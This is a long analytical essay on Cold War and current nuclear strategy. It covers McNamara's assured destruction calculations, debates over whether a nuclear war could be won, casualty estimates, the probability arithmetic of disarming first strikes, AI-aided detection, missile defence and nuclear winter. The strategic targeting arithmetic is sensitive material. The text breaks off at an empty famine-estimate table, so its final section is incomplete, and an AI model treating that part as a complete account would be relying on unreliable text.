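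The plan depended on Soviet leaders keeping weapons in reserve even as American missiles destroyed those weapons. In its 1962 report, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee described two hypothetical wars that opened with attacks on nuclear forces, and both ended with massive attacks on cities. In 1963 the staff studied how to end a nuclear war on acceptable terms. One officer warned that readers might object that the study "makes the unreal seem possible".

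The speech also strengthened the case for larger forces. Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* describes how the Air Force used McNamara's strategy to justify more Minuteman missiles, new bombers and even a first strike, just as he was deciding that the build-up had to stop. Strategic forces already cost $15 billion a year, a third of the defence budget. Counterforce sets no natural limit on spending. If each Soviet missile silo requires two American warheads, every 100 new silos require 200 more warheads.

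On 12 September 1963, General Leon Johnson, who directed the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, told Kennedy that neither side could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear exchange between 1964 and 1968, even if the United States struck first. A year earlier, the subcommittee had judged that the balance would favour the United States. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

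Johnson concluded that nuclear war was impossible as long as rational people governed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that if both sides believed neither would use nuclear weapons, one might push the other past what it could tolerate. A government that believed nobody could win a nuclear war might therefore take risks that could start one.

### The curve that justified a ceiling

McNamara needed a rule for when to stop buying missiles, and he chose assured destruction. Under this standard, a force was large enough if it could absorb an attack and still destroy a set share of the attacker's people and industry. He explained it to President Johnson in December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He thought destroying about a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet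 industry would be intolerable to any industrial country. In 1968 he publicly gave a lower standard of a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter, but his staff could calculate what each additional warhead would do. They assumed that each one-megaton warhead would hit the most valuable remaining target and that Soviet citizens would have little protection from fallout. The last column below is calculated from the deaths in the other columns.

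| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet dead (millions) | Industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80% | 22,500 |

The first 400 warheads pass both thresholds. The next 400 add only three percentage points of industrial destruction, because the largest cities are already destroyed. After about the first 850, each additional warhead would hit a town of fewer than 20,000 people.

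A one-megaton warhead counts as one equivalent megaton, a measure of blast area that grows with the two-thirds power of yield. To compare another force with the curve, a planner works out how many of its warheads would arrive and converts them to equivalent megatons. Suppose that, after losses at each of Wohlstetter's hurdles, 410 of a country's 1,000 single-warhead missiles reach their targets. They meet the standard if each warhead yields one megaton, but at half a megaton each they amount to only about 260 equivalent megatons, which would kill just over 50 million people, slightly short of the standard.

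McNamara calculated that, after a Soviet first strike, the missiles he had already authorised could still kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of industry if the United States aimed them all at cities. Sending bombers with another 600 weapons would kill 10 to 15 million more people but raise the share of industry destroyed by only a percentage point or two. He therefore saw no need for a new Air Force bomber that would cost $8.9 to $11.5 billion for 200 aircraft.

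The flattening curve is a good argument against buying more weapons to aim at cities, but the thresholds are harder to defend. A quarter of the population is near the point where the curve begins to flatten, and McNamara gave no evidence that Soviet leaders would accept the loss of 30 million people but not 55 million.

The ceiling also limited missiles but not warheads. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara proposed keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles but fitting 400 of them with several warheads that could each hit a different target. He planned to do the same with new submarine missiles. The United States could therefore stop adding missiles and still greatly increase the number of targets it could attack.

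### A budget rule, a condition and a targeting policy

"Assured destruction" can mean a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, a condition that two rivals are in, or a plan to attack cities. Much confusion about American strategy comes from treating these as the same.

By August 1963, Pentagon officials were using the term in budget papers to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles. In a comment later published by the Office of the Historian, a sceptical reader inside the government predicted that Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's analysts, would answer criticism by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". The suspicion was reasonable, because the size of the force depended partly on bargaining with Congress and the services as well as on the curve. But the rule gave McNamara a way to refuse further requests, and his successor, Clifford, still used it to judge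 whether American forces were adequate in the July 1968 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson*.

Two countries are in mutual assured destruction, or MAD, if each can destroy the other after being attacked, whatever their doctrines or wishes. McNamara calculated that 100 Soviet ten-megaton warheads could kill 88 million Americans and destroy 39 percent of American industry. He also examined whether the United States could escape MAD by spending more. In one hypothetical war in the 1970s, 163 million of 210 million Americans would die without new defences. Spending $5 billion on civil defence would reduce the deaths to 120 million. Spending $30 billion on a mixture of defences and counterforce weapons would reduce them to 41 million, but only if every system worked and the Soviet Union delayed its attack on American cities.

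These programmes could have saved tens of millions of lives, so McNamara did not dismiss damage limitation altogether. But he objected that the Soviet Union could cancel much of the gain by building more missiles, for less than the American defences would cost. In his fiscal 1968 memorandum he estimated that even if the United States struck first in 1971, with the forces he had already approved, 28 percent of Americans would die. Defence and a disarming first strike were the two ways to make a nuclear war winnable, and both still left far more people dead than peace would.

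American officers did not aim all their weapons at cities. The SIOP guidance that the Joint Staff reviewed in June 1964 still required 95 percent damage to the most important nuclear targets, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). It also called for destroying the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. Kennedy's officials had pressed the military for more options, and the revised plan, SIOP-63, allowed a president to attack only military targets or to spare some countries. The strikes remained so large that one insider called the options "five choices for massive retaliation".

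McNamara told Johnson that the American force should include some capability to destroy Soviet weapons before they were launched. If the Soviet Union attacked American bases first and waited an hour before attacking cities, American missiles could destroy many of the weapons it was holding back. If it attacked cities at the outset, the missiles would be much less useful, because they could destroy only the weapons it had not yet launched. McNamara could not know which the Soviet Union would do, so he wanted the capability as a hedge. Firing the whole American force at cities would give up that hedge, and warheads beyond the first 400 or so would achieve little more.

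Trying to limit the damage in this way is consistent with believing that nobody can win a nuclear war. But attacks on military targets would still have killed many civilians, because many bases were near cities and surface explosions spread fallout. Planners expected enormous numbers of civilian deaths from SIOP-62, even though most of its aim points were not urban-industrial. McNamara estimated that once missiles had destroyed the main Soviet cities, bombers attacking only military targets would kill about as many people through fallout as they would by attacking the remaining cities.

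McNamara wrote that Soviet leaders seemed to see American forces "as a potential first strike threat", and he thought this was why they were putting their new SS-11 missiles in dispersed, hardened silos. He expected the number of hardened Soviet launchers to grow from about 200 in 1966 to about 500 in 1968. That would make a Soviet second strike more secure and give American planners several hundred more targets.

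## The argument that a nuclear war could be won, from 1977 to now

McNamara's analysts had calculated that after the first few hundred warheads, each additional one achieved little. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States and was still building, which was hard to explain if its leaders saw things the same way. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, thought they did not. He put his explanation in the title of a July 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a ...". That October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported him saying at a dinner talk that most of President Carter's officials had wrongly accepted the theory of mutual destruction.

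Pipes's claim was about Soviet beliefs. Three years later, two American strategists, Colin Gray and Keith Payne, argued that the United States should itself plan to win a nuclear war.

### Pipes on Soviet doctrine

Pipes explained his reasoning again in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (1986). In his account, Soviet planners decided after Stalin's death that nuclear weapons would determine who won the next world war. They therefore built heavy land-based missiles that could destroy most of America's retaliatory weapons at the start of a war. To limit the damage from the remaining weapons, they also hardened silos, built shelters for the leadership, planned evacuations and kept anti-missile interceptors around Moscow. A government that accepted mutual assured destruction would have little reason to do this,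 since it would expect ruin either way.

Pipes did not think Soviet leaders wanted a war, though he added that Hitler had not wanted one either. In Friel's (2012) summary, Pipes claimed that if a general war broke out, the Soviet aim would be to survive it and recover quickly, which is different from planning to start one.

Other writers thought Soviet leaders would tolerate losses that Americans would not. Reason's *Soviet Realism* (1981) argued that Soviet leaders had learned from their history that a country could lose much of its population and territory and still win. In the formula pV − C, C is the value that the people deciding place on what they would lose. If Reason was right, Americans who calculated that no prize could justify such losses were describing only their own preferences.

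Pipes had some influence on policy. In 1976 he led a secret panel, which included Paul Nitze, that reviewed the intelligence on Soviet strategy. One member recalled, in an interview archived by WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the panel found that the Soviets had a strategy for fighting a nuclear war and forces to match it. Carter's officials rejected the finding, but a later study for his national security adviser reached a similar one. On 25 July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which, according to the Air Force officer Branch, required American nuclear forces to become more flexible and able to attack hardened targets. In *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981), Gray called the war-fighting view of Soviet doctrine "now, belatedly, the conventional wisdom".

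Pipes's argument is weak where it infers beliefs from preparations. A government may build shelters and aim at enemy missiles because it expects to win, or because it fears a war it cannot prevent and wants to limit its losses. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* described a Soviet effort to survive a war and defeat the main enemy, but also treated that effort as a way to deter war. A Soviet historian who applied Pipes's method to SIOP-62, which included an option to strike first on warning, could have concluded that Americans also thought they could win.

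### What Soviet officers said later

Much better evidence came from the Soviet side as the Cold War ended. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a 1995 study by BDM, a Pentagon contractor whose staff had interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials.

The interviews showed that a Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, the leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. When an officer asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to press a button, Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would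 be catastrophic. Official ideology still held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that this evidence does not support Pipes.

Brezhnev had said much the same in public. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that he called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness" several times. Pipes could dismiss such remarks as propaganda, but a secret study that Soviet officials wrote for each other is harder to dismiss.

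The interviews did support some of Pipes's claims. Soviet leaders had wanted superiority, especially in long-range land-based missiles. Military leaders had also sought the ability to pre-empt an American attack by striking once they saw the enemy preparing to launch, and this remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. But the officers gave different reasons from those Pipes had given. Nearly all of them thought the United States was preparing a first strike. American silos looked poorly protected and close together in satellite photographs, and the Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be for attacking first. The defence industry also had great political power, and delivered more missiles than the armed forces had asked for. When someone proposed cutting back, industry officials objected that it would put people out of work.

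The interviews are imperfect evidence, because people forget and officers talking to Americans about a collapsing state had reasons to sound peaceful. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industrialists had set the size of the force. But former American officials whom BDM interviewed, including James Schlesinger, a secretary of defense in the 1970s, generally agreed that the Soviet Union had not seen nuclear war as winnable. American estimates also supported this view. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, government studies put Soviet deaths in an all-out American attack at between 50 and 100 million if people stayed where they were.

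Pipes therefore seems to have been right about many of the Soviet preparations but wrong that Soviet leaders believed they could win. This was only partly reassuring, because the leaders had kept the option of striking first even though they were sure they could not win.

### Why Gray and Payne wanted a theory of victory

Gray's case rested on a gap in American policy, not on what Soviet leaders believed. In *Nuclear strategy* (1979), he argued that if deterrence failed, a president would have to choose between surrendering and fighting on without a clear strategy. He called for a theory of victory, an account of how military action would lead to a political result worth having. Gray and Payne (1980) turned this into a programme in *Victory is Possible*. They wrote that a nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, could have a wide range of outcomes. They thought that officials who assumed nobody could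 survive one were making that true by neglecting the defences that might save people.

They started from America's promises to its allies. NATO and the United States had accepted weaker conventional forces than the Soviet Union's. Gray wrote in *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) that the United States would therefore very likely be the side that had to escalate to nuclear weapons, after some disaster in western Europe or the Persian Gulf. A president would then have to ask, "Am I deterred?" If the Soviet reply would destroy every American city, the answer was yes, and this had long been the weakness of American promises to defend allies.

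Like Kahn, Gray concluded that the United States had to be able to survive carrying out its own threat. Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* argued that this ability would help in smaller conflicts, because a state that could win the final nuclear exchange could escalate any crisis, reasonably sure that its opponent would not do the same.

The next step was to choose targets. Gray argued that Soviet leaders feared more for the Soviet state than for its citizens. Threatening to kill tens of millions of people in their homes was therefore a poor way to deter them, as well as terrible. Gray and Payne wanted to aim at Soviet nuclear forces, to reduce retaliation, and at the country's leaders, their communications and the security police. They thought that such a centralised state might fall apart without its government in Moscow, and they wanted the war to end with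 a political order that the West could accept.

Finally, the United States had to protect its own people. Gray did not trust any single defence, so he listed several that would work together:

- hunting Soviet missile submarines;
- several layers of defence against ballistic missiles;
- air defence of the United States;
- civil defence and hardened industry;
- preparations for the country's survival and recovery.

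Gray and Payne wanted to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery". They expected their combination of attack and defence to limit deaths to about 20 million, or one American in eleven. In their article, they argued that a president could no longer credibly threaten a nuclear strike, and should not launch one, if American deaths would reach roughly 100 million. Arms Control Wonk instead describes 100 million as the upper end of the losses they accepted.

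Gray defined winning as the United States attaining its political objectives while the Soviet Union did not attain its own. That definition leaves out American losses, which he treated as a separate condition. As with Kahn's postwar states, a war with 20 million deaths would count as a win only if the alternative was worse. Suppose that, with peace at 0, a Soviet conquest of Europe and the Gulf is worth −40 to the United States, an unlimited nuclear war −100, and a war with good defences −25. Gray and Payne's programme would then make fighting better than giving in but still worse than peace, and they never claimed otherwise.

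The defences might not be able to do so much. Suppose 5,000 Soviet warheads could reach the United States. If an American first strike destroyed 80 percent of them and defences stopped 80 percent of the rest, 200 would arrive. On McNamara's curve for the Soviet Union, 200 one-megaton warheads would kill 46 million people, and 100 would kill 25 million. If American cities were about as exposed, the first strike and the defences would each have to stop 86 percent of the warheads it faced to limit deaths to 25 million. Shelters could reduce deaths further, but deaths would rise quickly if the strike, the defences or the shelters performed worse than expected.

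Targeting the Soviet leadership also caused a problem. If American missiles killed the leaders, nobody in Moscow could order the surviving submarines to stop. A government that expects to lose its leaders at the outset also has a reason to arrange for retaliation without them. Some officers BDM interviewed said that the Soviet Union had deployed a system that could launch missiles automatically, for use only in crises. One general said that the country had explored such systems but stopped because they were too dangerous.

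The Reagan administration took up some of these ideas. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, signed a secret planning document in March 1982 that required American forces to "prevail" even in a long nuclear war and still have weapons in reserve when it ended. After the document leaked, Weinberger insisted that he was planning to deter such a war, and Reagan was already saying in public that a nuclear war would have no winners. General David Jones, the departing chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that a nuclear exchange could stay limited or last long, and called preparing fully for a long one "a bottomless pit". The argument still has supporters. In February 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Gray had been president, published a collection of his writings with a foreword by Payne.

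### The dispute over 15,000 deaths

Senators had already tested the claim that a nuclear war could spare most civilians. In March 1974 Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union might attack only American nuclear forces, and that the United States needed weapons to reply in kind. A senator asked how many people would die. Schlesinger answered that he was talking about "casualties of 15,000, 20,000, 25,000", as von Hippel and Kurokawa quote him in *Citizen Scientist*. He called this horrendous but far better than the alternative. In the same testimony he spoke of "hundreds of thousands".

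Some senators did not believe him. In September he returned with computer calculations showing that an attack on all 1,054 American missile silos, with a one-megaton warhead for each, would kill about 800,000 people. The senators asked the new Office of Technology Assessment to check the work, and its expert panel reported in February 1975 that the estimates were much too low.

The panel found that the Pentagon's analysts, in calculating the deaths from an attack, had assumed that the warheads would explode too high for their fireballs to touch the ground. An explosion at that height throws up little radioactive dust, but it would also leave the silos undamaged, so the attack would have failed.

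The analysts had made other generous assumptions too, which the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel described in *Limited Nuclear War* (Scientific American, 1976). The analysts assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. Halving the assumed protection from shelters raised estimated deaths by more than half. For one of the attacks, the calculations gave three times as many casualties with typical March winds as with June winds. They also left out cancers, genetic defects and the breakdown of food and medical supplies.

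When the analysts tried more realistic attacks, in July 1975, they got these results:

| Soviet attack | American dead | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two one-megaton warheads on each silo, plus attacks on bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% |
| Two three-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million | 80% |

The highest figure is roughly 900 times the middle of Schlesinger's original range. Nearly all of the increase came from fallout. If two one-megaton warheads exploded at ground level at each of the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, a 20-mile-an-hour wind would carry fallout that could kill people indoors as far as the border of Illinois and Indiana. A 60-mile-an-hour wind would carry it to Virginia.

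Drell and von Hippel concluded that any attack that did enough damage to be militarily useful would kill millions. Even after the heaviest attack in the table, more than 200 American land-based missiles would survive, along with bombers on alert and submarines at sea. The Air Force then paid the RAND Corporation to look for a less deadly attack, and RAND found one that would kill 1 to 3 million people. That is still about a hundred times Schlesinger's first estimate, but it shows how much the death toll depends on the attacker's aims.

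The revised figures do not refute Gray and Payne outright, since 18 million is below the 20 million they were prepared to accept. But the 18 million was the toll from an attack that spared the cities, and the 20 million was supposed to cover the whole war. The civil defence they relied on would also have needed far more preparation than anyone had attempted. American plans from 1962, which the government never carried out, called for 25 staff for every 100 people in a shelter, including 10 or 12 who would need training. Sheltering 200 million people would have meant training at least 20 million.

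### Jervis's reply

Robert Jervis objected to the idea of nuclear superiority itself in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) and later in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). Before 1945, he argued, a stronger army protected its country by beating the other army. A country with more nuclear weapons than its enemy cannot protect itself this way if enough of the enemy's weapons will survive to destroy its cities. Like Brodie and Oppenheimer before him, he concluded that having more weapons would then make little difference.

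Leitenberg (2026) argues that this condition is hard to escape because the locations of cities hardly change, so the number of warheads needed to ruin a country stays roughly constant as arsenals grow. Both powers had long since built so many warheads that no plausible enemy attack would leave either with fewer than that number.

Jervis also answered Gray's question about whether a president would be deterred. A Soviet leader considering an invasion of western Europe had to ask the same question, because the invasion might escalate beyond anyone's control. As in Schelling's contests of risk, the outcome would depend on which side cared more about the issue. More warheads do not make western Europe more valuable to Washington or the destruction of Moscow easier to bear. Jervis thought Gray and others were treating nuclear war like conventional war, in which the side that does better at each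 stage can expect to win.

This reply is persuasive where its premise holds, but leaders may behave as if superiority matters even when it does not. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted. That is a small sample, and several of the crises involved the same two rivals, so the result is suggestive at best. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined about 200 coercive threats and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states.

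The other way to counter Jervis's argument is to dispute its premise. A side that could destroy nearly all the other's weapons before they were launched would have the kind of superiority that he said no longer existed.

### What it takes to disarm an enemy

Suppose a country has 300 missile silos and an attacker aims two warheads at each. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. On average, 12 of the 300 silos would survive.

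The attacker has a 96 percent chance of destroying any particular silo, but its chance of destroying all 300 is 0.96 to the 300th power, or about one in 200,000.

| Chance per warhead | Warheads per silo | Average number of silos left | Chance of destroying all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 12 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 95% | 2 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 95% | 3 | 0.04 | 96% |

Raising each warhead's chance of success from 80 to 95 percent cuts the chance that both warheads fail from 4 percent to 0.25 percent. The attacker's chance of complete success rises from close to zero to almost even.

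Even then, attacking may not be worthwhile. Suppose the attacker values victory at 10 and loses 20 for each missile that survives and hits a city. If an average of 0.75 missiles survive, the expected loss is 15, which is more than victory is worth, so it should not attack. With three warheads per silo, the expected loss falls below 1, and the war is worth fighting in this example. The claim that nobody can win a nuclear war therefore depends partly on engineering and could become false.

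The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so that one warhead missing doesn't change the chance that the next will miss. In practice the same fault may affect many warheads. If the silos are stronger than the attacker thinks, a silo that survives the first warhead will probably survive the second. In the extreme case, where both warheads at a silo always succeed or fail together, 20 percent of the silos survive instead of 4 percent, or 60 silos instead of 12. Drell and von Hippel described another problem, called fratricide, in which the first explosions destroy or deflect warheads that arrive later. An attacker could avoid it only with almost perfect timing, and could not rehearse an attack on 300 silos.

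The calculation also leaves out submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker could destroy all 300 silos and still face dozens of warheads from a single submarine it had failed to find. Hitting a silo mainly takes accuracy, since its location is known. To hit a submarine or a missile on a truck, the attacker has to find it and track it until the warhead arrives.

### Lieber and Press

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, thought the engineering had changed. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), they wrote that "the age of MAD" was nearing an end and that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike.

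Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last years. Lieber and Press built a computer model of a surprise American attack on the remaining forces. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones to the forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned every target at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile, because gaps in Russia's warning system might hide these until it was too late.

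In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. Lieber and Press reported that the result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they had assumed, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. China was even more vulnerable, since it had only 18 intercontinental missiles in fixed positions.

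The model depended on surprise. In peacetime Russia kept most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile missiles in their garrisons, where an attacker could find them, but it could send them out during a crisis. A first strike was therefore least likely to work in a crisis, when an American president was most likely to consider one. If a government launched its missiles on warning, the attacker would hit empty silos.

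Arms Control Wonk accepts that Lieber and Press were right about American primacy but adds that Russia and China noticed it. Russia rebuilt its strategic forces once it could afford to, and China began to build mobile and submarine-launched missiles that could carry several warheads each. On that view, such a lead pushes rivals to build the forces that end it, as the atomic scientists predicted in 1945.

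In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press widened the argument from one country's lead to a change in technology. States had protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, and Lieber and Press argued that both methods were losing their value. In 1985 an American land-based missile warhead had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 74 percent chance. Submarine-launched missiles had been useless for a disarming strike but became one of the best weapons for it, as the chance for each warhead rose from 9 percent to about 80. In the example with 300 silos, firing two warheads at each silo would leave about 248 intact at the 1985 rate and 12 at the 2017 rate.

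Greater accuracy also reopened the dispute over civilian deaths. An accurate warhead can destroy a silo with a much smaller explosion, high enough above the ground to produce little fallout. Lieber and Press compared two hypothetical attacks on the same five sites in North Korea. In their model, large explosions at ground level killed millions, but very small explosions in the air produced almost no fallout. Drell and von Hippel had said that a militarily useful attack would kill millions. If Lieber and Press were right, that conclusion depended on the weapons of the 1970s.

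Hiding is harder to overcome. Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than outsiders knew, so concealment may never have been as reliable as deterrence theorists assumed. But an attacker has to find and destroy nearly every launcher. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one and then an 80 percent chance of hitting it before it moves away. On average, the attacker destroys 72 and 28 survive. To get the average number of survivors below one, it needs a better than 99 percent chance of both finding and hitting each launcher. Delay makes this much harder, because if a launcher can drive in any direction, the area it could have reached quadruples each time the delay doubles.

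In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter asked whether the United States should try to keep the ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack. They thought it was unlikely to succeed, that the ability would add little to deterrence, and that preparing for it would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis. Their argument holds even if China lost some of its missiles, because the harm from a handful of surviving warheads would outweigh the value of most things the two countries might fight over.

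### AI, sensors and missile defence

AI could help an attacker with the slowest part of the problem, sorting radar images, signals and sonar recordings quickly enough to act on them. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered whether AI might let a state find all its rival's weapons, disable the rival's command system or intercept whatever it launched. They doubted it would make any leader confident enough to attack. Seawater absorbs or scatters most signals within a short distance, and better analysis cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. A leader would also have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a nuclear war.

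The defender can use AI too. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argued that AI may be at least as useful for deception as for detection, for example by making decoys that fool an enemy's sensors. If each of the 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have to find and destroy 1,000 objects to be sure of destroying every launcher.

The effect of missile defence depends heavily on who strikes first. If 300 missiles are fired at a defence that stops 80 percent of them, 60 get through. If a first strike has already reduced the 300 to 12, the same defence lets through an average of 2.4, though the chance of stopping all 12 is only about 7 percent. Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that the defences the United States might plausibly build would be useful mainly after an American first strike.

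In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield, which he later named Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Early that year, a study panel of the American Physical Society reported on the narrower problem of defending against a small North Korean attack. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. The panel estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 of them to try to stop ten solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession. At the same ratio, it would need about 19,000 to try to stop the 12 missiles left over from the example. Better interceptors might reduce the number needed, but an opponent can raise it again by adding missiles or decoys.

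The case that one large nuclear power could disarm another and escape retaliation remains weak for now. It is stronger when the target has a small arsenal, especially if it has no submarines and few mobile launchers.

Drell and von Hippel called the technical obstacles to a disarming strike "almost beside the point", because a government that feared losing its missiles, even wrongly, might launch them on warning or strike first in a crisis. A programme that raised the chance of destroying each silo from 80 to 95 percent would therefore increase the danger of war well before it made victory likely. Even an attacker that destroyed every enemy weapon would have exposed its own people to the global effects of hundreds of nuclear explosions.

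## Whether nuclear winter would ruin even an unanswered attacker

Every argument so far that a nuclear war would ruin the side that starts it depends on retaliation, so none would apply to a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons. According to the theory of nuclear winter, even that strike could ruin the attacker. Smoke from burning cities could rise above the rain clouds, spread around the world and dim the sun for years, so harvests would fail in the attacker's country too. If so, C in the formula pV − C would be enormous even if victory were certain and the enemy never retaliated.

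### From a burning city to a famine

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away, and the blast that follows can start more by breaking gas pipes. The Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometres. With enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides. According to a rule drawn from the Second World War and given in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, light winds, and half the buildings in the area burning at once. Parts of Hamburg had 120 to 470 kilograms per square metre. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills.

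Fires that are short of oxygen produce soot, and its effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. Higher up, soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Once it reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, it can stay for years, cooling the land below, which shortens growing seasons and reduces harvests. How many people starve depends on how governments and traders respond.

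Small disagreements at each step of this chain multiply. If 100 bombs each set fire to 13 square kilometres of a city with 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, those areas contain 260 million tonnes of fuel. If all of it burns and 2 percent becomes soot, the fires produce 5.2 million tonnes of soot, and if rain removes a fifth of that on the way up, about 4.2 million tonnes remain. If the fuel, the share that burns and the share that becomes soot are each halved, and rain removes four-fifths of the soot, 130,000 tonnes remain, 32 times less.

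The middle of the chain has the best support. Physicists understand fairly well how a layer of particles cools the ground, and volcanic eruptions provide evidence of the effect. After Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed in New England and farmers sold animals they could no longer feed. Forest fires provide a partial test of how smoke rises into the stratosphere. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* describes how smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 got there and lingered for months. But the largest recent forest fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and they cannot show how much smoke a burning city would send there.

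The evidence is weaker for the first and last steps of the causal chain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, places the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how ecosystems and people would respond.

### Nuclear winter and nuclear autumn

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that forest fires after a nuclear war would darken the sky for weeks. The next year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in *Science*, known by their initials as TTAPS. They added smoke from cities, which hold far more fuel per acre than forests. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures inland fell to about −20 °C and stayed below freezing for months. They also calculated that 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the world's arsenals, might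 cause a severe freeze if all the weapons hit cities.

Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no winds, seasons or oceans. Oceans hold enough heat to keep coasts much warmer. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and oceans, the land cooled much less and recovered sooner. In 1986 they argued that the result was more like autumn than winter, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable.

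This "nuclear autumn" criticism was right about the TTAPS temperatures, but crops can fail well above freezing. A spell of October weather in July can ruin a rice harvest. An international study for the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment had concluded in 1985 that more people might die of hunger than from the explosions.

In 2007 Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues studied the problem again with models that reached higher into the atmosphere and covered a decade rather than weeks or months. In these models, sunlight lifted the soot so high that it stayed up for years. The cooling was generally less sudden than in TTAPS but lasted much longer. Joshua Coupe told Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, that in a later simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, global temperatures approached 10 °C below normal after two or three years.

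That simulation began with 150 million tonnes of soot, which has become the standard figure for a full-scale war. But the TTAPS scientists estimated in 1990 that such a war could produce anything from 20 to 290 million tonnes (cited in Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*).

### The famine estimates

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after six possible nuclear wars. They fed the results of climate simulations into models of maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and ocean fish, then used national food statistics to estimate the effect on other crops and on livestock.

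| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
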